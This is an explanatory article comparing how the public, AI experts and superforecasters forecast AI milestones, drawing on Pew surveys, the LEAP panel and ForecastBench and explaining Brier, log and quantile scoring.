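# How the public, AI experts and superforecasters predict near-term AI milestones, and who has been right

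## Who is being compared and how a forecast is scored

A forecast of an artificial intelligence (AI) milestone is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, or how widely people will use them, by a stated date. The milestone has to be something an outsider can check, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), the share of working hours in which people use a chatbot, or the share of taxi rides without a driver. Pollsters ask ordinary adults about the future of AI, and academics ask AI researchers. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has also asked people with a record of accurate forecasts in other fields. The groups often give different answers.

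For years, nobody could say whose AI forecasts were right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that surveys of AI experts in the mid-2010s mostly recorded opinion, and that researchers only later tried to write questions with outcomes anyone could look up. The paper describes LEAP, a recurring survey that began in 2025. The institute that runs LEAP also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, and the first outcomes from that contest are now known, so some of its forecasts can be checked. Interpreting the results requires care about who answered and what they were asked.

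### The groups

A public sample is a group of ordinary adults used to represent a population. Some pollsters draw it at random, as Pew Research Center did for its 2025 study of adults and AI experts; others take volunteers from an online panel. Both then weight the answers, so that if the sample has too few people over 65, each answer from someone over 65 counts for more. LEAP used volunteers. Murphy and colleagues invited about 2,600 people who had already taken part in the institute's studies, then recruited extra Republicans over 50 and extra people without a college degree to fill gaps. They weighted the final 1,400 respondents to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. The typical respondent spent 29 minutes on each survey and wrote out reasons, for $8, whereas Pew's regular panel surveys are meant to take ten to fifteen minutes. People willing to do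 that are probably more attentive than average, and weighting can't correct for this because the census doesn't measure attentiveness.

The word "expert" is used even more loosely. Most earlier surveys sampled authors from the main AI conferences. LEAP counts 339 people as AI experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It weights the four groups equally, so half of any LEAP "expert" figure comes from economists and policy specialists, few of whom build AI systems. The people who responded also differed from those invited. Ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about advanced AI is common, were found among 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted for both traits and found that their main results barely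 changed, though this does not rule out bias from traits they didn't record.

Superforecasters got their name from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Six teams assigned probabilities to hundreds of questions about world politics. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which gathered thousands of online volunteers and pooled their answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* puts the number of volunteers between 2,200 and 3,900. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and 74% were US citizens. They included a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer. After the first year, the project put the top 2%, about 60 people, into elite teams.

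Someone can finish in the top 2% of a contest by luck, so the test of superforecasters' skill is whether the same people stay on top afterwards. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that they did, for two years in a row and across hundreds of questions. Teamwork may explain some of this, since members of the elite teams shared news and questioned one another more than other participants did. The often repeated figure that superforecasters beat career intelligence analysts by almost 30% deserves less weight, because much of the data behind it is classified and an analyst of one region is hardly a subject expert on all the others. A good record in geopolitics also does not guarantee skill at predicting AI benchmark scores.

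Good Judgment Inc. recruits newer superforecasters from the most accurate users of its forecasting website, Good Judgment Open (GJ Open). Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) describe a process for finding such people that takes thousands of forecasters, hundreds of questions and several years. Everyone else on the site belongs to an open forecasting crowd. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* invites "anyone and everyone" to take part, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, is just as open. These users are members of the public in the sense that nobody vetted them, but they chose forecasting as a pastime, so their average doesn't show what most adults expect.

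### Four kinds of answer

A percentage in a headline can be a share of people or a probability, and readers easily confuse the two. If a survey finds that 60% of adults think driverless taxis will be common by 2030, the 60% is the share who lean towards yes, not the probability they give the outcome. If everyone in a town had to answer yes or no, the share saying yes would fall from 100% to zero if everyone's estimate dropped from 55% to 45%. Without a probability to compare with the outcome, a scorer can only count how many people leaned the right way, and only if the question specified an event that someone can check. Most of Pew's 2025 questions about AI's impact over the next twenty years can't be scored even this way because, as Murphy and colleagues point out, they don't specify a measurable outcome.

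In one LEAP question, panellists estimate what percentage of the panel will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress when asked at the end of 2030. Their answers are forecasts of vote shares, but the paper's summary presents the averages as the probability of each scenario. A panellist who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" would answer 50% for that scenario, and so would one who sees equal chances that everyone or no one will choose it.

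Forecasts are easiest to score when they give the probability that an event will happen by a deadline. For example, LEAP's panellists gave probabilities that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by certain dates.

Forecasts given as dates are hard to score. When a survey reports that AI experts expect an event in 2047, that is usually the year by which the typical respondent gives it even odds, and the same respondent may well give it a one-in-ten chance of happening before 2030. No error can be computed until the event happens or the year passes. The year also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two medians from a single survey of AI researchers: 2047 for machines that outperform humans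 at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time to allow for that. They note that even when the definition stays the same, a change of framing can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

For most quantities, LEAP panellists give three numbers, or quantiles: a median forecast, which the outcome is as likely to exceed as not; a low value, with a 25% chance that the outcome falls below it; and a high value, with a 25% chance that the outcome lands above it. The organisers also report a panel median, which is the middle answer across the panel. On the share of US work hours that generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) will assist in 2030, the middle half of the experts gave median forecasts between 9% and 30%, a range that measures disagreement among them. The typical low and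 high values, 9% and 28%, measure how unsure a single expert is.

Every kind of answer needs a resolution, which is a decision on how the question came out, made under rules fixed beforehand. LEAP's question on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, resolves to the best score reported by the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI. If no credible report exists, the institute decides with at least three outside experts. Even carefully drafted questions sometimes fail. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in school lessons because panellists had read it in opposite ways. Where no data exist, they plan to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the resolution date, so forecasts will be scored against expert opinion. The data can also change. Panellists saw a figure of 2% for the current share of work hours with AI assistance, but a later version of the same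 study puts it nearer 4%.

### Scoring a probability

For a yes-or-no event, write f for the stated probability and o for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

(f − o)²

and lower is better. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 on every question. The log score takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

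−ln f if the event happens, −ln(1 − f) if it does not.

In this form, lower is again better. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens gets an infinite log score but a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the log score, so figures from the two sites can't be compared directly.

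The square in the Brier score may look arbitrary, since the plain distance |f − o|, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists beside the other two, would be simpler. The trouble with it appears once a forecaster thinks about her own score. If she believes the chance is p, her expected distance is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + f(1 − 2p),

a straight line in f. For any p below one half the lowest point on that line is f = 0, so a person who thinks an event 30% likely does best by saying 0%. Her expected Brier score is

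p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

and this is lowest at f = p, the honest answer. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes and a worse one by reporting anything else. The Brier and log scores both qualify. LEAP ties prizes to rules of this kind, though Murphy and colleagues concede that large prizes for the top few can still tempt people towards extreme answers.

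### One event and three forecasts

In an invented example, three groups put the chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of next year at 2%, 10% and 25%.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
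| 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

The 25% group scores best if the system passes, although it too thought a pass unlikely, and the 2% group scores best if the system does not pass. Suppose the true chance was 10%. The group that forecast 10% was exactly right, but it cannot score best on this question because one of the other two forecasts is always closer to the outcome. It does better only in expectation, with an average Brier score of 0.090, against 0.096 for the 2% group and 0.113 for the 25% group.

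Those gaps are small, so it takes many questions to see them. With ten independent questions of the same kind, the 10% group has the best average only if exactly one of the ten events happens, which has about a 39% chance. With a hundred questions, the group comes first about 87% of the time.

Surprises carry more information than non-events. If the system passes, the 25% group gave that outcome 12.5 times the probability that the 2% group did. If it fails, the 2% group gave that outcome only 1.3 times the probability that the 25% group did. Still, a group that forecasts 25% for everything will have occasional successes like this, and people remember them better than the many small penalties in between.

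Independence is the catch in all these sums. One new model can push up the scores on four mathematics benchmarks at once, and whoever expected fast progress then collects four wins for a single insight, or a single piece of luck. If the scores on n questions correlate with one another at an average of ρ, the questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, a continuously updated test of forecasting ability, illustrate the difference with everyday events. Whether the US stock market reaches a record has nothing much to do with whether Spain wins the World Cup, but a lot to do with whether a recession begins. Questions about AI benchmarks are mostly of the stock-market-and-recession sort.

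### Scoring quantities, and calibration

For a single number the obvious measure is the distance between forecast and outcome, or its square. LEAP uses the square, under which a forecaster does best by giving the average of what she expects. Quantiles need something lopsided. For an outcome x and a forecast q of the value that the outcome has a chance τ of falling below, the penalty is

τ(x − q) if the outcome lies above the forecast, (1 − τ)(q − x) if it lies below.

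If a forecaster gives 10, 20 and 40 as her 25%, 50% and 75% values and the outcome is 30, her penalties are 0.25 × 20 = 5, 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. At the 25% value, an overshoot is penalized three times as much as an undershoot of the same size, and the reverse is true at the 75% value. She therefore minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the quantiles she actually believes.

Errors measured in different units, such as percentage points and dollars, can't be averaged directly. Scorers therefore rescale the scores on each question first, typically by subtracting that question's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. This is why some results on AI forecasts are reported in standard deviations.

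Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. To measure it, sort N forecasts into bins by stated probability. In each bin k, which holds n_k forecasts, compare the average probability f_k with the share of events that happened, o_k:

(1/N) × Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)².

A forecaster's calibration error is zero if events given a 10% chance happen one time in ten, events given a 70% chance happen seven times in ten, and so on. But a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Someone who knows that a tenth of such events happen can say 10% every time and have no calibration error, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Measuring calibration also requires many outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of attempts to predict human-level AI.

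### Yardsticks and pooled forecasts

A Brier score of 0.09 may be excellent or poor; it depends on how hard the questions were. Scorers deal with this by setting forecasters against a mechanical rule. The "no change" rule keeps every quantity at its latest measured value and assumes that nothing new happens. Trend extrapolation continues the recent rate of change, which sounds equally mechanical but involves a choice. If use of some tool rose from 10% to 20% of adults in the past year, "no change" gives 20% for next year, a straight line gives 30%, and another doubling gives 40%. The scorer ought to pick the curve before seeing the outcome. A common way to state the comparison is

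skill = 1 − (forecaster's average penalty / yardstick's average penalty),

so that zero means no better than the rule and a negative number means worse.

Both rules are hard to beat. In the invented case, "no change" amounts to a forecast of 0%, which earns a perfect score nine times out of ten. Its expected Brier score is 0.100, which is better than the 25% group's and slightly worse than that of the group that had the chance exactly right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat either rule on the 38 questions with known outcomes, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or slow-moving figures that kept to their trend.

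The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. This gave weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but no evidence that it beat the trend line.

Part of the gain is plain arithmetic. If a group averages its members' forecasts f_i into a pooled forecast F, then

(F − o)² = average of (f_i − o)² − average of (f_i − F)².

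The pooled forecast's penalty equals the members' average penalty minus the variance of their forecasts, so it can never be worse than that average. If three members forecast 2%, 10% and 25%, the pooled forecast is 12.3%. If the event then happens, the pooled forecast's penalty is 0.769, while the members' average penalty is 0.778.

That identity doesn't hold for the median, but on every question the median is at least as close to the outcome as half the members' forecasts are. Individual members do that well on some questions but not others, so most of them do worse than the median over a long series. One extreme forecast also moves the median less than it moves the average, and Murphy and colleagues note that the simple median performs well across many settings. These advantages depend on members erring in different directions, so if nearly everyone in a group underestimates AI, the group's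 median will too.

### Reading a comparison in order

Readers can best judge a claim that one group forecasts better than another by asking, in this order, who answered, what exactly they were asked, what the deadline was, which outcome their forecasts were scored against, and what benchmark they were compared with. The human part of ForecastBench is a good example to practice on. On its 200 questions, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121 (lower is better), a gap too large to attribute to chance.

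Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them an hour to answer 20 questions. The 39 superforecasters had nine days, and from about halfway through they could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Each group was scored on its median forecast for each question, which was based on at least 40 answers for the public and about eight for the superforecasters. The larger pool of answers will have helped the public's score, while the extra time and discussion will have helped the superforecasters'.

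Forecasters gave probabilities for events such as a rise in a share price, a chess player's rating or the number of protests in a country. The questions covered a broad mix of topics without emphasizing AI, so the ranking may not hold for AI milestones. The scored questions drawn from datasets had deadlines 7 to 180 days ahead, whereas most AI surveys cover periods of years.

Karger and colleagues took outcomes from published data where they could. For unresolved questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, they used the latest crowd forecast, so part of the score measures agreement with other forecasters. The 200 questions produced 498 scored forecasts because many had several deadlines. These forecasts are not all independent, since a forecaster who is wrong about protests at 30 days is likely to be wrong at 90.

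The paper compares each group's score with 0.25, the score for an uninformed forecast of 50%. Both groups did much better than that, as they should, because most people can see that some events are more likely than others. A score of 0.121 corresponds to a typical gap of about 35 percentage points between forecast and outcome, and 0.096 to about 31. The public's median forecast was closer to the outcome than the other group's on 22% of the questions.

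## Reading Pew's 2025 surveys as forecasts

ForecastBench's participants gave probabilities for events weeks or months away, whereas Pew Research Center asked Americans about the next twenty years and had them choose among answers such as "somewhat positive" or "fewer jobs". *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of ordinary adults with those of AI experts. The report came out in April 2025, but everyone had answered by the end of October 2024.

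### Who answered

Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults between 12 and 18 August 2024. All belonged to its American Trends Panel, a standing group that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Of the panel members invited, 91% answered, but the response rate falls to 3% when it also counts households that never joined the panel and members who dropped out. Pew weighted the answers to match the population on age, education, race, party and other traits. It also weighted on how often people use the internet and whether they volunteer, which should correct for some of the differences between people who join panels and people who don't.

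To find experts, Pew listed everyone who had spoken or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 and seemed to live in the United States. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a research meeting on machine learning, to the AI in Finance Summit New York. About 12% of those listed, 1,013 people, completed the survey between 14 August and 31 October. Pew did not weight their answers, because there is no census of AI experts to weight them to. Of these experts, three quarters were men, two thirds worked at a college or university, and 40% were still students.

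Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts in October and November 2024. It chose them for variety in sex, race and employer, so their remarks can illustrate the survey answers but can't be counted as additional responses.

Pew's respondents answered in 2024, before any of the events of 2025 or 2026 that their answers might be judged against. In August 2024, 28% of adults had heard nothing at all about AI chatbots, and only a third had ever used one. Pew's questions asked about the next twenty years, a period that ends in 2044.

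### What the two groups expected

Over the next 20 years, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, while 15% of experts and 35% of the public expected a negative one. The gap was wider on how people do their jobs, where 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect, and about as wide on the economy (69% and 21%). The public was most hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected a positive effect, compared with 84% of experts. The two groups gave similar answers only where both were pessimistic. On elections, 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect.

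Sixty-four percent of the public and 39% of experts said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country. Only 5% of the public expected more jobs, compared with 19% of experts. McClain and colleagues also asked about ten occupations.

| Occupation | Public: fewer jobs | Experts: fewer jobs | Public: not sure | Experts: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% | 13% | 2% |
| Factory workers | 67% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
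| Journalists | 59% | 60% | 19% | 6% |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% | 16% | 3% |
| Musicians | 45% | 35% | 20% | 6% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% | 20% | 4% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% | 21% | 5% |
| Mental health therapists | 29% | 27% | 26% | 6% |
| Medical doctors | 28% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% | 23% | 6% |

Each respondent saw only five of the ten occupations, so each expert figure is based on about 500 people and has a sampling error of four or five points. The small differences on journalists, software engineers and therapists could therefore be due to chance. The therapist row also doesn't show that 27% of experts expected more jobs for therapists, compared with only 12% of the public.

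People who answered "not sure" did not make a forecast, and there were far more of them in the public sample than among the experts. Leaving them out raises the share expecting fewer jobs overall to 77% of the public and 43% of experts, which widens the gap from 25 points to 34. The gap on teachers also widens, from 12 points to about 21, but the gap on truck drivers narrows from 29 points to 24. The public was even less sure outside the job questions, with 30% unsure what AI would do to the environment and 28% unsure about criminal justice.

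### The truck driver gap

The public and the experts disagreed more about truck drivers than about any other occupation. Although the public was more pessimistic than the experts about jobs in general, it was less pessimistic about truck drivers, and 42% of adults thought AI would make little difference to them. One of the experts Pew interviewed thought that "they'll be gone in 10, 20 years probably".

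Answers to another set of questions in the same surveys help explain this. Pew asked whether AI as it stood in 2024 would do eight tasks better or worse than the people who do them for a living. The two groups differed most on driving someone from one place to another, which 51% of experts and 19% of the public said AI would do better.

The public seems to accept that driverless vehicles would put drivers out of work. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 4,631 members of Pew's panel in late 2021, in which 85% expected job losses among ride-hailing and delivery drivers if driverless cars became widespread. Unlike that question, the 2024 question about truck drivers did not include the condition that driverless vehicles become widespread. The most likely interpretation is that most people doubted driverless trucks would become common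 within twenty years.

The wording may also have affected the answers, because Pew asked what "artificial intelligence" would do to truck drivers and never mentioned driverless trucks. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 29% of people named chatbots as the first kind of AI that came to mind, while fewer than one in 200 named driverless cars. Someone picturing ChatGPT has little reason to expect it to replace truckers. Few people could draw on their own experience either, since 93% of adults had never ridden in a driverless car as of the same month, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Waymo's driverless taxis now serve at least ten US cities, but city taxis are weak evidence about long-distance freight.

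### Expecting change and welcoming it

Pew's report mixes predictions, such as "fewer jobs", with judgements, such as "a positive impact", often side by side. Two people who expect exactly the same 2044 can disagree about whether AI's impact is positive. The headline gap of 56% to 17% is a difference in judgements, not predictions.

The public had little enthusiasm for AI, but expected it to be more capable and more harmful than experts did. Besides the 64% who expected fewer jobs, 40% of adults thought AI was extremely or very likely to think on its own within 20 years, compared with 25% of experts. For major harm to humans, the figures were 35% of adults and 20% of experts. Close to half of the experts called each of these outcomes unlikely.

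Many people expected a large disruption from AI without thinking it would be good on balance. Pew asked every adult in the sample about both jobs and AI's overall effect. Of these adults, 64% expected fewer jobs and 17% expected a positive effect. Even if everyone in the second group also expected fewer jobs, that leaves at least 47% of adults who expected fewer jobs and did not expect a positive effect.

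*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. In it, 36% thought AI had been made out to be a smaller deal than it really is, 21% thought it had been made out to be a bigger deal, and 36% found the descriptions about right. Half were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Since only 21% of all respondents found AI overhyped, more than half of the concerned group did not. In separate ratings, 57% called the risks to society high, 25% called the benefits high, and 15% called both high.

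The hype question doesn't specify in what way AI is a bigger or smaller deal, so a person who thinks the news underplays voice-cloning scams could answer "smaller" without expecting AI to become much more capable.

Other results suggest that the public may have underrated AI in some areas. Only 17% of the public thought AI extremely or very likely to make humans more productive, compared with 74% of experts, and 45% of the public thought it unlikely. This seems inconsistent with expecting fewer jobs, since a firm that makes the same goods with fewer workers produces more per worker. People may have taken the question to be about human abilities. When Kennedy and colleagues asked those who rated AI's risks as high for their main reason, the most common answer was that AI erodes human skills and connections. On each of the eight present-day tasks, the public was also less likely than the experts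 to say that AI would beat people, though the difference on writing songs was only two points. Evidence that the public underrated AI has to come from questions about what AI can do, because low enthusiasm is equally consistent with high expectations.

### What anyone can check, and when

Hardly any of these answers can be checked yet. Those about the present come closest to being checkable. Of the experts, 79% said people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults reported doing so themselves. Either the experts overestimated, or people don't notice the AI in their spam filters and map apps, and only records of actual use could show which. The answers about the eight tasks are also hard to check. Crash statistics can help show whether AI drives better than people, and trials can help show whether it diagnoses better, but Pew didn't specify how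 to measure "better", and a fair check would have to use the AI systems of 2024.

The job questions can be checked in 2044 against the number of cashiers, truck drivers and lawyers in the country. A scorer could then count how many people in each group leaned the right way, but the wording creates two problems. "Fewer" could mean fewer than in 2024 or fewer than there would have been without AI, and in a growing population the second can be true when the first is false. AI also has to be the cause, and online shopping can reduce the number of cashiers without any help from AI. Scoring by headcount alone would avoid both problems, but Pew didn't ask quite that question. The productivity item has the same weakness, because statistics on output per hour don't separate the part due to AI.

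No statistic will settle whether AI's effect on the country was positive. LEAP later put a Pew question to its own panel, which helps in comparing the groups but doesn't make the answer easier to score. "Think on its own" and "major harm" have no agreed threshold. In Pew's surveys, 22% of experts and 6% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people happier, but happiness surveys couldn't show that AI had caused an increase. When Pew asked whether AI would ever reach a point where respondents would trust it to make important decisions for them, 51% of experts and 13% of the public said yes. Because the question has no deadline, a yes may eventually prove correct, but a no can never be confirmed.

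### Disagreement among the experts

Among the experts, 63% of men expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. The gap was much smaller among the public, at 22% and 12%. Male experts were also more hopeful about school education (68% of men and 42% of women), medical care (89% and 72%) and the environment (43% and 18%). Men made up about three quarters of the expert sample, which raised the overall figure to 56%. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still some 33 points above the public.

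The male and female experts all work on AI and came from the same list of conferences, so the 27-point difference between them doesn't come from some knowing about AI and others not. Part of it might come from their fields, if more of the women study fairness and ethics, but McClain and colleagues don't break the answers down by conference. Either way, the difference is a reason not to attribute the whole gap between experts and the public on this question to knowledge. Male and female experts hardly differed in their worry about job loss.

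Experts' outlook varied less by employer, with 63% of those at private companies and 55% of those at universities expecting a positive effect. They differed more on trust. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Experts under 30, many of them presumably students, were about as optimistic as those over 45.

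### What the public has told Pew since

Pew's later surveys have covered only the public, so they can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults how AI would affect the total number of jobs, and 71% expected fewer, up from 64% two years earlier (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The rise is well beyond sampling error, and Pew used the same wording in both years (Pew Research Center, 2026, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*). The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, while fewer people were unsure (14%, down from 16%) or thought AI would make little difference (10%, down from 14%). The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

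Answers to the question about AI's overall effect are harder to compare over time because Pew changed "the U.S." to "society" in the wording. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 16% of adults expected a positive effect over 20 years and 40% a negative one, compared with 17% and 35% in 2024. The new wording could account for some or all of the five-point rise in negative answers. In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, which suggests that the public doesn't think AI has stalled. About half of adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, though Pew had reworded that question as well.

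The public is evenly divided on AI in medicine. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 37% of adults in June 2026 thought using AI in diagnosis and treatment would lead to better health for patients, 36% thought it would lead to worse, and 26% expected little difference. The 37% is not directly comparable with the 44% who were hopeful about medical care in 2024, because that question was broader. Pew asked the narrower question in 2022 and got much the same overall result, but younger and older adults have since moved in opposite directions. The share of adults under 30 expecting worse health rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of those 65 and over expecting better health rose by eight points to 42%. This question comes closer than most of Pew's to one that evidence could answer, because medical trials measure patients' health, although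 it too lacks a deadline.

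## Comparing the three groups on the same questions

Pew surveyed ordinary adults and AI experts but no superforecasters, and asked mostly for opinions. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asks all three groups the same questions and collects numerical forecasts. When Murphy and colleagues reported on the first three survey waves in November 2025, the panel included 60 superforecasters as well as the 339 experts and 1,400 members of the public.

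### How the panel works

The institute sends out five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. By July 2026 it had completed ten waves. The questions cover what goes into AI, such as investment and electricity, as well as what AI systems can do, how many people use them and how they change society. Panellists see how each question will be resolved and the latest measured value, if there is one. Their written reasons for the first three waves ran to 1.7 million words, nearly two thirds of them from the public.

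The institute found its superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc. It invited 67 and 60 took part, so there was little room for self-selection. The typical superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the typical expert and 29 for the typical member of the public. Experts earned about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and the public $8.

If members of the public answered carelessly, their forecasts might differ from the experts' for reasons unrelated to what they believe about AI. Murphy and colleagues checked for this among 832 public participants who had forecast 24 short-term events, such as share prices and temperatures, in an earlier project. On LEAP's AI questions, the half with the better record on those events predicted less progress than the other half in 28% of forecasts and more in 22%, with no clear difference in the rest. So weaker forecasters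 don't seem to be lowering the public's forecasts of AI progress. But both halves come from the same pool of engaged online participants, so we can't tell from this test how less attentive adults would have answered.

### How often the groups differ

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts where it is clear which direction means more AI progress. They left out job numbers, for example, because fast progress might raise or lower employment. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of these forecasts and more in 21%, and in 9% the difference was too small to tell from chance. Superforecasters were much closer to the experts. They predicted less progress in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%, and in 69% the difference was too small to tell from chance.

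The 68 forecasts come from 14 questions, because each combination of year and quantile counts separately. Nine of the forecasts come from one question, about drugs discovered with AI. Those nine include four of the roughly 14 forecasts in which the public predicted more progress than the experts, and all three in which superforecasters did. The forecasts are therefore not independent, and the percentages show only roughly which group predicted more progress.

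Whether a difference between groups is statistically significant depends partly on their size. With only about 60 superforecasters, a gap has to be large to reach significance. On the middle forecast for AI-discovered drugs in 2027, superforecasters differed from experts by 0.14 on a standard measure of the gap between two groups, which was not statistically significant. On the high forecast for the same year, the public differed from experts by only 0.09, but this was significant because more than a thousand people answered. Some of the superforecasters' apparent agreement with experts is therefore due to their small number.

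The measure is Cliff's δ. Pick one expert and one member of the public at random and compare their forecasts; then

δ = P(the expert predicts more progress) − P(the expert predicts less).

The measure compares each expert with each member of the public. It is 0 if neither group tends to predict more progress and 1 if every expert predicts more than every member of the public. Over the 68 forecasts it was 0.16, which means that, ignoring ties, the expert predicts more progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public in 42%. When experts are compared with superforecasters, it was 0.098, or about 55% to 45%. Murphy and colleagues describe the 0.16 as an expert being "16% more likely" to predict faster progress, which is easy to misread as a bigger gap. Many members of the public expect more from AI than many experts do.

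The experts' field of work made little difference to their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on all 68 forecasts. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not clearly more sceptical about AI than the other groups, nor industry staff clearly more enthusiastic, despite their reputations. These groups are small too, so the study could have missed modest differences. Still, a different mix of experts would probably not have closed the gap with the public.

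### The widest gaps

To ask about AI's overall effect on society, the institute used a scale from the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by impact, much as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity or the car, and level 9 is for a technology of the millennium, such as the printing press. Level 10 is for something as momentous as the rise of humans. Panellists gave the probability that AI would be at each level at the end of 2040.

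| Forecast | Public | Experts | Gap in points | Public's figure as a share of experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least a "technology of the century" by 2040 (average probability) | 43% | 63% | 20 | 68% |
| AI is at least a "technology of the millennium" by 2040 (average probability) | 22% | 32% | 10 | 69% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs, 2040 (median) | 15% | 25% | 10 | 60% |
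| "AI-engaged" papers in physics, materials science and medicine, 2030 (approximate) | 21% | 30% | 9 | 70% |

Of these four gaps, the one on AI's place beside electricity and the car is the widest in percentage points, and the one on drugs is the widest in proportion. The public also expected less than experts did on a mathematics benchmark, AI-assisted working hours and driverless taxi rides. The mathematics gap was wider than any of the four in percentage points, and the working-hours gap was slightly wider than any of them in proportion.

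The row on papers is the least exact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median forecasts of 25% to 30% for experts, depending on the field, and 20% to 24% for the public. Murphy and colleagues give higher figures, 32% to 37% for experts and 27% to 30% for the public. The public's forecast is lower in every field in both sets of figures, but the gap could be as small as five points. Both groups expected a steep rise, since the researchers whose method the institute will use to settle the question put the share at about 3% in 2022.

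The superforecasters' median forecast for AI-discovered drugs' share of sales in 2040 was 45%, three times the public's. This was the only question in the first three waves on which they expected clearly more than the experts. On other questions, including AI's overall impact, they tended to be more cautious than the experts. They were also very unsure about drugs, with typical low and high values of 21% and 80%, compared with 10% and 43% for experts and 10% and 23% for the public. The public's forecast was both the lowest and the most confident. If AI-discovered drugs reach a quarter of sales in 2040, the result will exceed the public's typical high value.

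The three groups' forecasts on the same question were much closer for earlier years. For 2027 the public's median was 2.5% and the experts' was 1.6%, and for 2030 the two groups' medians were statistically indistinguishable. From 2027 to 2040 the public expected a sixfold increase and experts a nearly sixteenfold one. Experts who know how long approval takes have good reason to forecast low early figures and a steep rise later, because a drug on sale in 2027 must have entered trials years ago, while one on sale in 2040 may not exist yet.

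### Where the gap closes or reverses

The three groups gave similar forecasts of AI's electricity use. Experts expected AI to use 4% of US electricity in 2027, 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040, and the public gave similar figures for all three years. Superforecasters were slightly lower, at 3%, 6% and 10%. The groups also gave similar chances of AI helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

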